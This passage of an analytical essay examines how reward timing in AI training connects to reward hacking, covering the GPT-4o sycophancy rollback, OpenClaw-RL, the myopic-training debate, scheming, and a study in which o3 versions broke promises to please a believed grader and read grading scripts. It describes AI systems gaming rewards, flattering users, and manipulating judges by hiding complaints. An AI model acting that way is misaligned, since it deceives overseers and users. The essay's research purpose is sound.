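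Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also easier to catch. In a simulated test it only produces a higher score, whereas people with work to do notice bad code and complain. They add, correctly, that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet, as OpenAI had found a year earlier.

### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

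In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

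Here the action is a whole response, and the score comes from a user's click. OpenAI doesn't report how long users took to click, but they can click as soon as they have read the response. OpenAI released new weights much later. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and each could combine many separately tested changes. During training the model wrote new responses that no user had rated, so OpenAI must have used the existing ratings to predict their scores, though it doesn't explain how.

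The GPT-4o case is weak evidence about learning during deployment in the sense of a model whose weights keep changing as people use it. GPT-4o learned from fresh samples and stored judgements, and months could pass between major updates. The long gap did not help because nobody used it to find out how the model's advice had turned out.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the problem, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. A user who is told their business plan is brilliant can click thumbs-up before trying the plan. Liang and colleagues measured the same gap between feedback and outcome in their shopping experiment.

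The later, longer account puts more emphasis on how OpenAI combined its rewards. It suggests that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably added to the shift toward flattery. Both explanations could be right. OpenAI could have separated them by giving the ratings the same weight but collecting them a week after each conversation, but it doesn't report doing this.

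OpenAI's checks before release also relied on quick reactions. In a small A/B test, the company looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of responses and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the new model. This test used much the same evidence as the reward, so it was unlikely to reveal what that evidence missed. OpenAI's other behaviour tests mostly looked good too, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The model's behaviour seemed slightly off to some expert testers, but OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

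Developers can also use people's later reactions without rewarding the model for them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to identify, from users' responses, when a model did something wrong. As long as nobody trains on the findings or uses them to choose between versions, the model has no incentive to influence them.

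### OpenClaw-RL and the next message

Neither company has published its training code. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system in enough detail to trace how a score gets from the user to the model's weights. OpenClaw is a personal assistant program that runs on the user's own computer. In OpenClaw-RL, the program sends its requests to a model on a training server, and each new request includes the reaction to the model's previous turn.

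Each action is one turn. A judge model reads the turn and the next message, which comes from either the user or a tool, and scores the turn 1, −1 or 0. The turn should get 1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool call succeeds. It should get −1 if the user asks for a correction or repeats the request, or if the tool reports an error. A 0 means the outcome is unclear, and the turn is left out of training unless the message also contains a usable correction.

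The wait for a turn's score can be a second when a tool replies or a day when a person does, but it always ends at the next message. Training runs whenever 16 samples have accumulated, while the model continues to serve users with its existing weights. GRPO normally compares several answers to the same prompt, but here each prompt gets only one, so Wang and colleagues use the turn's score directly as its advantage. Later turns don't contribute to that advantage, so the training is myopic, with each turn treated as one step.

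OpenClaw-RL can wait any length of time for a reaction, but it judges each action only by the next message. In the email assistant example, the message after action 2 is the mail program's confirmation that it has sent the email. The judge's instructions call for a positive score when a tool succeeds, so the email gets 1 even if it is rude. If the friendly reply enters the conversation after action 6, an unrelated chore, it counts as evidence about that chore instead. This method works well when a user is revising a text with the assistant, but badly when the outcome arrives several tool calls later.

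The user's next message can also include a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judge turns this into a hint, and the system adds the hint to the original prompt and has the model recompute the probability of each token in its old answer. The change in a token's log-probability becomes its training signal, which is positive if the hint made the token more likely and negative if it made the token less likely. A token that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 gets about 0.69. One that falls from 0.5 to 0.01 would get about −3.9, but the system cuts this to −1 so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate the update. The system then weights these numbers by how likely the model was to choose each token. The user's remark therefore gives different tokens different credit, but only within the latest turn.

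Wang and colleagues tested the personal assistant on simulated users. Jackson and colleagues regard such users as the hardest part of a simulation to get right. A language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all working on school maths problems and each with a preference about style. Training counted as successful once the assistant's first response suited the user in three sessions in a row. The table shows how many sessions this took, averaged over five trials.

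| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes and leaves the weights alone | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Changing the weights was faster than taking notes when users shared a model, but not when each user had a separate one. Sharing also makes bad feedback more serious, because one person's misleading corrections would change everyone's assistant. Wang and colleagues name poisoned feedback and leaks of private information as unsolved problems for real deployment.

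The simulated teacher wanted friendly comments, which the researchers identified by phrases such as "well done!". Before training, the assistant's comment on one exercise was "Correct answer: 189 hours." Afterwards it wrote several lines of praise, including "Brilliant work!" The training succeeded in producing the comments the teacher wanted, and it took only about eleven sessions. A user who wanted praise for every plan could presumably teach the assistant to give it just as fast.

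Wang and colleagues also trained agents on benchmark tasks, where they could vary the reward under controlled conditions. They added the final outcome to each step's own score, which extends the horizon to the end of the task. Compared with using the outcome alone, this raised the result from 0.19 to 0.25 on tool-calling tasks and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks in a graphical interface. The step scores came from a judge, so they gave the trainer new information as well as more precise credit.

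### What the libraries had assumed

| | Composer | GPT-4o update | OpenClaw-RL, personal assistant | Typical library run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Edits and other responses; exact unit unpublished | One response | One turn | One answer or rollout |
| Event that supplies the score | Users' responses | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The next message | A reward function returns a number |
| Wait for the score | Usually under an hour | Not published | Until the next message | Usually as long as the function takes to run |
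| Horizon | Not published | End of the response | One turn | End of the answer or rollout |
| New weights | As often as every five hours | Five major updates in about a year | Every 16 samples | Every batch |

A standard trainer can get a score whenever it needs one by calling a reward function, while Composer and OpenClaw-RL have to collect scores when users provide them. Wang and colleagues write that earlier training software, including OpenRLHF and verl, assumes batch data collection and can't learn continuously from live use. But they built OpenClaw-RL on slime, one of the asynchronous libraries in Hugging Face's survey. The libraries made it awkward to learn from scores that arrive on users' schedules, but a small research team could still add support for it.

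Their paper also shows that the word "online" has more than one meaning. It describes GRPO and similar methods as "batch-offline", with fixed datasets and separate phases for collecting data and training. Hugging Face calls GRPO online because the algorithm trains on fresh samples.

Cursor's account is good evidence that a company can train a widely used model on reactions that arrive up to an hour late, but it doesn't show that an hour is better than a minute or a week. Neither company's A/B tests compared models trained on the same reactions with different delays. The companies also choose what to publish. Cursor's post promoted its method and described two hacks it had already fixed, while OpenAI explained its ratings reward after it had to withdraw the update. A company that tried to learn from week-old feedback and gave up would have little reason to write about it.

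Cursor expects to wait longer for user feedback as agents take on longer tasks. Users may return only every few hours or less often, and they will then judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer. If it takes more than five hours to arrive, it will concern a version of Composer that Cursor has already replaced, and the company will have to slow its updates or train on older data.

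## The written debate: do arguments about myopia depend on software conventions?

Years before Cursor trained a model on hour-old reactions, safety researchers argued in essays and comment threads about whether short-sighted training could work and whether it would make AI safer. Software conventions can have distorted only the arguments that rely on a timing the software happens to use. One way to check an argument is to change the timing it assumes and see whether its conclusion still follows.

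### Ngo's case against myopic training

In the 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo defines a myopic learner as one trained with γ = 0. Such a learner passes no credit back from later steps, so the score for each action has to include an estimate of everything that action will lead to. Ngo measures steps by time in the outside world, not by the model's exchanges. If two AI systems debate a question and get one reward at the end, the training still counts as myopic, as long as the reward does not depend on what the debate later causes. This definition does not count an hour of tool calls as a single step.

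Ngo's main complaint is that approvals are hard to get right. To train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the developers needed only a rule for recognizing a won game. If they had needed to approve each move as it was played, they would have had to judge moves better than the program did. Ngo thinks this would have delayed the project by years or decades.

Ngo also argues that the extra effort does not in itself make the agent safer. If the approvals are perfect, myopic training and ordinary training favour the same policies, so an agent that plans far ahead does well under both. This follows from the mathematics of approvals and rewards, whatever the software, as long as the agent can't influence the scores.

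### The email that nobody has answered yet

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected in the comments that a supervisor could watch a whole episode before approving any of the actions in it. Ngo's reply used the example of an agent that sends an email. With myopic training, Ngo wrote, "you need to figure this out now". With ordinary training, the supervisor can give 0, wait for the response and then give a high or low reward, which the algorithm passes back to the email. Ngo said that myopic training can't do this "in the current paradigm". (The comment doesn't come from a bystander. Its writer mentions having just edited the essay to clear up the point, so it must be Ngo's.)

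Shah agreed only in the narrow sense that Gym's `step` function returns a reward after each action. But most deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't use those rewards until the episode ends or they have collected a lot of experience. A supervisor could therefore decide the rewards at that point, and only the code would have to change.

This exchange is the closest the debate comes to documenting a software convention that supports a conclusion. Ngo's claim about the email relies on each action's score being final before the next action. Theory doesn't require that, and the claim fails if a program can go back and assign the score to the email, which then gets full credit even at γ = 0. But the convention didn't mislead anyone for long. In the same comment, Ngo asked why a supervisor couldn't wait until the end, an option the edited essay calls *semi-myopia*. Shah's remark shows only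 that Gym's design matches Ngo's assumption, which Ngo may have got from somewhere else.

The complaint about AlphaGo still applies after the change. A reply can be credited to the one email it answers, but a won game depends on some two hundred moves, and nobody knows which of them mattered. A program could credit the win to every move, but that is ordinary training with γ = 1. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help with plans that take decades either, and Ngo accepts that any training method would then need predictions. So the handicap is real for Go and for very long plans, and small for outcomes that arrive soon and can clearly be credited to one action.

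### Does waiting undo the safety benefit?

Ngo thought that semi-myopia would make training more competitive but also more open to manipulation. If a series of actions leads the supervisor to think that the final result is wonderful, and the supervisor rates the actions after seeing that result, all of them will get high ratings. Training will then reinforce the whole series, as ordinary training would.

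The risk depends on how the late score reaches the actions. Suppose the assistant's polite email draws a complaint 30% of the time. The judge reads the inbox after action 6 and scores the email 1 if there is no complaint and 0 if there is one, so the polite email averages 0.7. Another version of the email asks the recipient to send complaints to an address that nobody reads. The judge never sees a complaint, so this version averages 1. Writing that score back to the action that sent the email reinforces the trick, whereas an overseer who scored the email immediately after reading it might give it 0.2.

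Suppose the assistant sends a rude email and deletes the complaint at action 4. If the software writes the inbox result back only to the email, the rude email gets a reward of 1, but the deletion gets no credit for the clean inbox because γ is 0. If the judge rates all six actions in light of the clean inbox, the deletion may get a high rating too. Writing one outcome back to one action therefore removes part of the protection, and judging every action with hindsight can remove nearly all of it.

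Shah's answer was to stop and judge before a manipulative plan has time to work. That requires knowing how long such a plan takes, which was also the difficulty with choosing a safe horizon in the MONA experiments. Ngo didn't think even an early cut-off would be enough. He gave the example of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, reads the predicted propaganda, is swayed by it and approves the paragraph. Ngo argued that if the supervisor's predictions were too vague to include the propaganda, they would also be too vague for the supervisor to approve the right nuts and bolts months before a rocket needs them.

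This argument doesn't depend on software conventions, because the supervisor predicts outcomes rather than waiting for them. It rests on the empirical premise that predictions good enough to train a capable agent would also leave the supervisor open to manipulation. Ngo suggested that a supervisor might make such predictions by running a second copy of the simulation. In one of the MONA experiments, Farquhar and colleagues later based approval on a simulated outcome of this kind, and reward hacking returned. That result supports Ngo's premise for simulated outcomes, but a person who thinks ahead without a simulation may be harder to manipulate.

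### What Shah was defending

Shah agreed with much of the essay, including its claims that approvals are harder to give and that perfect approvals are equivalent to perfect rewards. Shah still disagreed about mistakes, arguing that a small error in a reward can give an agent an incentive to cause a catastrophe, while a small error in an approval probably can't. In a well-known example of a flawed reward, a boat-racing agent learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person approving each action would not have approved the circling.

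Shah accepted that a person handing out rewards would probably have prevented it too, but thought that people are better at giving approvals than rewards. Ngo disagreed about myopic agents good enough to compete with ordinary ones. Ngo also argued that if a supervisor approves whatever leads to more berries, the agent will learn to gather power for the sake of berries, just as it would if each berry earned a reward. Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo thought that a supervisor could penalize the same thing through the reward.

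Much of the confusion came from changing the judge's information and the optimization horizon at the same time. Shah was comparing methods that differ only in the horizon. Ngo's essay at first changed the judge's information too, and Ngo later admitted to having confused the matter. Gym does combine the two, since each call to `step` returns a score before the next action. But people can make this mistake without any software, because "judge each action by itself" can refer to either the judge's information or the optimization horizon.

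Shah's conclusion doesn't depend on setting the discount factor γ to 0. Shah conceded that someone could convert a person's approvals into equivalent rewards and train with a long horizon, and that this wouldn't encourage catastrophes either. The reason to keep γ at 0 is practical. The approvals already assign credit, and with a longer horizon the algorithm would have to compute that assignment again.

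The evidence for Shah's claim about errors is thin. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approvals in their gridworld, short-sighted agents mostly became worse at the task. This result fits the claim, but random errors are an easy test. A supervisor who always errs in the same direction, like Ngo's reader of propaganda, could do more harm.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

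Evan Hubinger, also a safety researcher, cared less about how developers train a model than about the finished model's cognition. A model has *myopic cognition* if it gives no weight to later consequences. Hubinger valued this as a protection against models that behave well in training in order to pursue other aims afterwards, and he found it plausible that non-myopic training could produce it. Ngo and Shah both doubted that myopic training was likely to produce myopic cognition.

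Hubinger's preferred method, *imitative amplification*, trains a model to copy the answers that a person would give with the help of copies of the model. A program measures how far the model's answer is from the person's, and nobody judges what effects the answer would have. Hubinger offered this as a counterexample to the propaganda story, because the model is rewarded for a manipulative paragraph only if the person would have written it too. Ngo accepted the point but didn't expect the method to compete with others. The participants never settled why a model trained to copy someone with a long-term goal would learn to copy instead of adopting the goal.

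By this stage "myopic training" had at least three meanings, which Hubinger listed. It could mean that γ is 0. It could mean that γ is 0 and the training also doesn't teach an agent to cooperate with its past self, which is what Krueger and colleagues tested. Or it could mean that no person looks at the model's output when scoring it. The definitions classify the same setups differently:

| Setup | γ = 0 | γ = 0 and no cooperation with a past self | No person looks at the output |
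|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer approves each email on sight, basic policy gradient | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, inside population-based training | Yes | Often not | No |
| Program compares each email with one the overseer wrote, basic policy gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Game emulator gives the score, γ = 0.99 | No | No | Yes |

Shah objected to the third definition because it would make most deep reinforcement learning myopic, as the last row shows. Only the first definition corresponds to a setting in the software, and it is the one Ngo's essay uses. Finding that γ = 0 does not prove either of the other properties, and a reader who thought it did would be misled partly by how easy γ is to look up.

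Abram Demski, another participant, thought it misleading to classify training by surface features such as whether the algorithm adds up several rewards. Demski suggested keeping the word "myopic" for training in which small errors in the score are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome, a property for which no library has a setting. Under this test, independent mistakes about separate questions would be acceptable, but a mistake that spread from one answer to many others would not be.

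The distinction between training and cognition holds regardless of reward timing, because it separates a fact about the training program from a fact about the model. One of Ngo's critics lost track of this distinction and realized after several rounds of argument that they had been discussing cognition while Ngo was discussing training, a misunderstanding with no obvious connection to software.

### Carlsmith's two kinds of episode

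In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. The answer depends partly on whether a model cares about anything after the current episode, so Carlsmith had to define "episode".

The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-seeming unit developers decide to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The *incentivized episode* is the time span that training directly pressures the model to care about. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because nothing that happens after 1 July could have affected the weights.

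Developers often assume that what they call an episode is also the period over which training optimizes reward, because the software resets the environment between episodes. Carlsmith warns against this with an example. Each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. If the code adds up rewards only within the day, a basic policy gradient method learns to take the point. If the code continues the sum into the next day with a discount of γ per day, giving is worth 10γ, which is more than 1 point whenever γ is above 0.1, even though the developers still call each day an episode.

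Now imagine that the email assistant's software starts a new episode every midnight. The conversation disappears, but the inbox and the people in it remain. The span that training rewards depends on the rest of the program:

| What the training process does | How far ahead it pushes the assistant to look |
|---|---|
| Uses γ = 0 | One step |
| Counts replies from the same day, with γ = 1 | Until midnight |
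| Adds Tuesday's reply to the record of Monday's email | Until the reply |
| Treats midnight as a time limit and bootstraps | Past midnight, according to an estimate |
| Keeps the version with the most replies in a month | Up to a month, probably more weakly |

The bootstrapping row is an awkward case for Carlsmith's definition, which counts only consequences that happen and then affect the weights, because a bootstrapped estimate is a prediction based on other episodes. The hopping robot that Pardo and colleagues trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for a million steps, although nothing that happened after step 200 of any episode could have affected its weights. Carlsmith deliberately leaves predictions out of the definition, but warns that they could produce models with long horizons from short incentivized episodes.

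Carlsmith also mentions people who may have made the opposite mistake, assuming that if an agent could give up reward now for more reward later, training must teach it to do so. He cites a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky as a possible example but says its meaning isn't entirely clear. This mistake makes training seem more far-sighted than it is, so an interface that made everyone think in single steps could hardly have caused it.

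The argument of *Scheming AIs* doesn't depend on where the software puts its resets, because Carlsmith defines the important unit without them. A software label could still mislead someone, and Carlsmith was worried enough to ask readers directly not to confuse his unit with the one the software labels. His worry is an expert's guess about readers, and no one has measured how many make the mistake.

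A short incentivized episode doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model either. A model trained to solve a maths problem in five minutes may want the problem solved no matter how long it takes. Training would penalize the model for using the five minutes to write a letter urging future mathematicians to solve the problem, but not for wanting it solved. Carlsmith adds that a model may not measure time by the calendar. An assistant might learn to finish within 100 clicks, whether its user takes a minute or a week to answer each message. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals extending past the episode more likely. If so, the software's unit of time could shape models' goals as well as researchers' arguments, though nobody seems to have tested this.

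### Does a model receive its reward?

Gym's documentation describes an agent that receives rewards and learns to maximize them. Two essays from 2022 deny that this describes a trained model.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it was probably "thinking" about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens those thoughts but doesn't automatically create a desire for reward. Turner called an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it would reliably choose the reward over completing the task when it could have only one, and expected that trained agents would not mainly be reward optimizers. A later note limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world to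 plan with.

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, reached a similar view by looking at how training loops work. The model acts, a reward function then scores the finished episodes, and an algorithm changes the weights, so the model itself never receives the reward. Ringer compares this to breeding the dogs that happen to sit on command and never giving any dog a biscuit.

Part of the dispute is about the word "agent". In RL-Glue, the agent program contains the policy and the learning algorithm, and it receives the reward. In Gym, the training program receives it. The neural network inside the program usually doesn't, because programmers normally give it only the observation. "The agent receives a reward" is therefore true of the program but usually not of the network, and neither interface distinguishes the two.

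Ringer's loop scores an episode after it ends, which resembles the libraries for language models more than Gym. The model doesn't see its reward under either timing, because Gym also sends the reward to the training program, though it does so at every step. The timing doesn't affect Turner's argument either, since a later reward may strengthen different thoughts but still works by strengthening thoughts. However, a comment below Ringer's essay points out that a programmer could let the network see the last reward by adding it to the next observation, which takes a line or two of code. Models don't see their rewards in common practice, but reinforcement learning doesn't require this.

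Ringer goes further and says it should be obvious that no learned goal will be to get more reward, because "The model doesn't even see the reward!" Ringer does infer a model's goals from a detail of the software, but the conclusion doesn't follow even if that detail never changes. People can work for a bonus they haven't seen, and a language model may have read a great deal about graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Ringer's essay also allows that training could produce a model with an internal goal closely correlated with reward, which nearly contradicts the stronger claim.

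Other critics objected to the scope of Turner's argument. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The question asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which ones. For example, a program that plans by predicting the reward of each possible move pursues predicted reward in a straightforward sense. This disagreement is about which kinds of algorithm pursue reward, so changing when the reward arrives wouldn't resolve it.

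### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, has since tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's these preferences were reversed. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

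The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's wishes and the leadership's. If they had described only the grader's wishes, a model trying to please its developers might have assumed that the developers shared them.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
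| Earlier in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters, such as the type of quotation mark, more than the earlier versions did. Comparisons that left out the grader, such as users against leadership, changed little. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were just better at absorbing documents.

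The network acted on a belief about the grader that it had picked up from text, and it didn't need to receive a number from `step` to do so. A model can therefore seek reward even without a reward input, which is strong evidence against Ringer's "obvious" conclusion.

The result is less decisive against Turner. When the later version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, which looks much like choosing reward over the task. But this was one type of task, and Turner's definition requires a reliable preference. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases graders only as a means to something else, and they used versions of o3 that had received no safety training. Turner had admitted to not analysing what happens when a language model enters reinforcement learning already trained on text, and the forecast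 now looks weakest in that case. It is still true, as a matter of logic, that selecting for reward doesn't by itself prove that a model wants reward.

The study also bears on Ngo's doubt that myopic training was needed to prevent tampering. Ngo's essay argued that an agent would be very unlikely to stumble on the code that computes its reward if developers took basic precautions. This assumes that the agent can't reach the reward code, which is normally true when a Gym environment runs a simple game. But coding agents work on computers that may also hold the grading script. In some tests, versions of o3 searched for or read that script in up to a third of runs. Although reading the script doesn't change it, this behavior makes accidental discovery a poor model of the danger. Ngo's conclusion therefore depends on a software convention, but one about security rather than reward timing.

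### Other explanations for the conventions

Even when an argument matches a software convention, it may not come from Gym. Rewards at every step were standard in decision theory and in RL-Glue long before Gym. Turner blames textbooks and surveys for the belief that agents pursue reward, quoting a standard textbook and a survey from 1996, and admits to having believed this through a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning. Ringer was confused because of not knowing how developers implement training, and a closer look at the implementation cleared up the confusion.

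Training efficiency is another explanation. Late scores leave processors idle or force the trainer to learn from old answers, so engineers would have had reason to prefer early scores regardless of what Gym's `step` function returned.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes a good general case that tools steer research. It argues that ideas sometimes win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules. Neural networks were cumbersome to write in either, so most researchers working on them used lower-level languages such as C++. Deep learning took about three decades to gain wide acceptance after its main components existed, largely because ordinary processors handled its calculations badly. Graphics chips, designed for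 games and films, turned out to handle them well.

Software conventions about reward timing create an obstacle similar to the hardware lottery, but much smaller. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, while adding late scores to a home-made training loop takes an afternoon. The lottery also affects which ideas get built and tested, so it may help explain why experiments on approval were so rare before 2020. It explains less about the reasoning people did on paper, where every timing is equally easy to consider.

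*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, takes up Hooker's argument but recalls the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's point that the reigning paradigm also shapes the tools. This is true of Gym, which was designed for researchers who already thought in terms of steps and rewards. If the theory produced both the software and the arguments, the two would match even if neither had affected the other.

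Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded with different hardware, and it is similarly hard to know whether arguments about myopia would differ with different software. No known survey asks researchers where their assumptions about reward timing came from, and no known citation study compares arguments by people who used Gym with arguments by people who didn't. Dates offer a weak check. Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents is older than Gym, so at least the idea of judging actions without waiting for their outcomes didn't come from Gym.

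Software may also have had more influence than the surviving threads show. The participants knew the algorithms well, and Shah could correct a point about Gym in two sentences. Someone who gave up on an idea because the library made it awkward would probably not have written an essay about it.

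## Interface designs that make other reward timings easy to test

To test whether a long optimization horizon or a long evidence window causes more reward hacking, a researcher has to change one and hold the other fixed. Gym's `step` makes this awkward because the reward it returns combines the judge's opinion, the time of delivery and the action that gets the credit. An interface could keep these three separate. The design described here draws on parts that already exist in separate libraries and papers, but nobody appears to have put them all together.

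### Feedback as separate records

```
# acting
observation = env.step(action)              # no reward
log.add(action_id, action, observation)

# judging, at any time, by any judge
feedback.add(action_id=2, judge="overseer", score=0.7,
             seen_up_to=2, delivered_at=6, may_revise=False)

# learning
signals = credit_rule(log, feedback, horizon=1)
learner.update(log, signals)

# evaluating, out of the learner's reach
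true_score = evaluate(log)
```

The environment returns only observations, including whether an episode has ended. A judge can add a feedback record at any time, even after the episode. Each record lists the action judged, the judge, the last event the judge had seen, the delivery time and whether the judge may revise the score. Users can replace the *credit rule*, the function that turns these records into a training signal for each action. The true score comes from the complete log and is used only to evaluate the agent.

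In the email example, there might be two records for action 2:

| Judge | Had seen events up to | Delivered | May revise? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Action 2 | After action 6 | No | 0.7 |
| Reply checker | The reply | After action 6 | Yes | 1 |

The email gets a credit of 0.7 if the credit rule uses only judgements made on sight, 1 if the rule assigns the outcome to the action that produced it, and 0.66 if the rule records the outcome when it is delivered and discounts it with γ = 0.9. A researcher can compute all three values from the same stored episode without rerunning the environment.

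An action without a record is unscored, so a 0 always means that a judge gave it a 0. If the recipient cancels the meeting the next day, the reply checker can change its 1 to a 0. A trainer that has already used the 1 can't undo that update exactly, because the weights have since changed, but it can train on the email again with the corrected score.

The overseer's record also shows that the opinion came before any flattery at action 3. A plain reward delivered after action 6 would not show this.

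The record should also identify the judge's training data. In a post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues write that approval must not include "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes". A network trained on a thousand old emails and their replies can score a new email before any reply arrives, but its scores still derive from past outcomes.

Parts of this design already work elsewhere. REALab separated the true reward from the feedback, and in OpenEnv's trajectory rubrics, the rule for assigning credit can be replaced. Heath built five sources of approval for Camera Dropbox, from a perfect overseer to a calibrated classifier, that all fit the same training loop.

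### When a reward exists but the agent can't see it

Gym requires a reward at every step. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a framework of the same name that removes this requirement. Its example is a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The spill is as bad as it would be with the owner at home, so the environment still generates a negative reward. A separate process, the *monitor*, determines whether the robot sees that reward. If not, the robot receives a symbol meaning "unobservable" instead of a number.

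Parisi and colleagues considered treating this as a delayed reward, since the owner will come home and find the wet floor. But the water might dry first, or the robot might learn to spill it where the owner never looks. The penalty would then never arrive, and the robot would learn that such spills are harmless.

The experiments compared five ways of handling a missing reward in a 3 × 3 grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and in two of the three versions some squares gave a reward of −10. In two versions, the agent could ask to see the current reward, at a penalty of 0.2. In the third, it had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off. Each method converged to the same policies in all 100 runs.

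| Treatment of a missing reward | What the agent learned | Versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | To cross penalty squares unmonitored and seek monitoring for the goal | 0 of 3 |
| Skip the update | To depend on monitoring, and to act at random when the button had switched it off | 0 of 3 |
| Estimate task rewards and fees separately, then maximize the sum | To walk into a wall from one square in the button version | 2 of 3 |
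| Estimate them separately, then put the task first | To leave the monitor running in the button version | 2 of 3 |
| Predict it from rewards seen earlier | The best policy | 3 of 3 |

The two treatments that solved nothing resemble what libraries for language models do. The optional time limit in verl turns a late score into 0, and TRL's newer connector skips unscored attempts. Skipping them is harmless only if scores go missing at random, but a poor email gives its recipient a reason not to reply, so its score is more likely to be missing.

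Prediction worked because the agent could eventually observe every reward and the monitor never altered the rewards it showed. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) drops the first condition. Its agent explores but is cautious about actions whose rewards it may never see. Agents can also apply their predictions to situations too different from the ones they learned from. Mohammedalamen calls this overgeneralization in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* and trains agents to act cautiously when they can't observe rewards.

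### Paying to see a reward

Human judgements cost money, so an agent might do better to request only some of them. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that sees its reward only if it accepts a penalty. They first presented the work in 2016, the year of Gym's release.

In the simplest version, the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards. The best strategy is to pay to see rewards for a while and then stop for good. The fees make the problem harder, as measured by *regret*, which here is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, plus the fees. In the worst case, regret grows with the number of rounds n as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when rewards are free to see. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is about 464 compared with 100. The difference comes from options that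 are nearly equal. Comparing them loses little reward when rewards are free to see, because either choice is almost as good, but each paid comparison adds the full fee.

Some rewards are not worth collecting. If the email assistant always begins by checking the calendar, a score for that action can't improve any decision.

Krueger and colleagues assume that a reward arrives without delay and that the agent can ask only about its current action. They call both assumptions simplifications and note that keeping a person on call is expensive. Feedback records make both assumptions unnecessary, because a judge can score an old action at any time.

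Hidden rewards also interfere with exploration. A common exploration method is *optimism*, in which the agent assumes that untested actions are good until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin far away and a button that reveals the coins' values but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent never presses the button because of the penalty. It therefore never learns what either coin is worth, and keeps taking the nearer one.

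The paper's exploration method directs the agent to whichever action it has tried least, regardless of reward. In tests with five kinds of monitor, it was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Randomly hiding positive and negative rewards half the time was enough to make the standard methods settle on worse policies. If researchers delay or hide rewards but keep the old exploration method, they could therefore mistake a failure of exploration for an effect of timing.

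### Extra signals in the same call

Two widely used extensions of Gymnasium return more than one number as feedback at each step. Safety-Gymnasium returns a cost separately from the reward, so `step` returns six values instead of five. A robot might earn reward for reaching a goal and incur a cost for knocking over a vase. The designer can set a limit on total cost and train the robot to earn as much reward as possible within it, rather than having to weigh vases against goals in a single reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this format to compare 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

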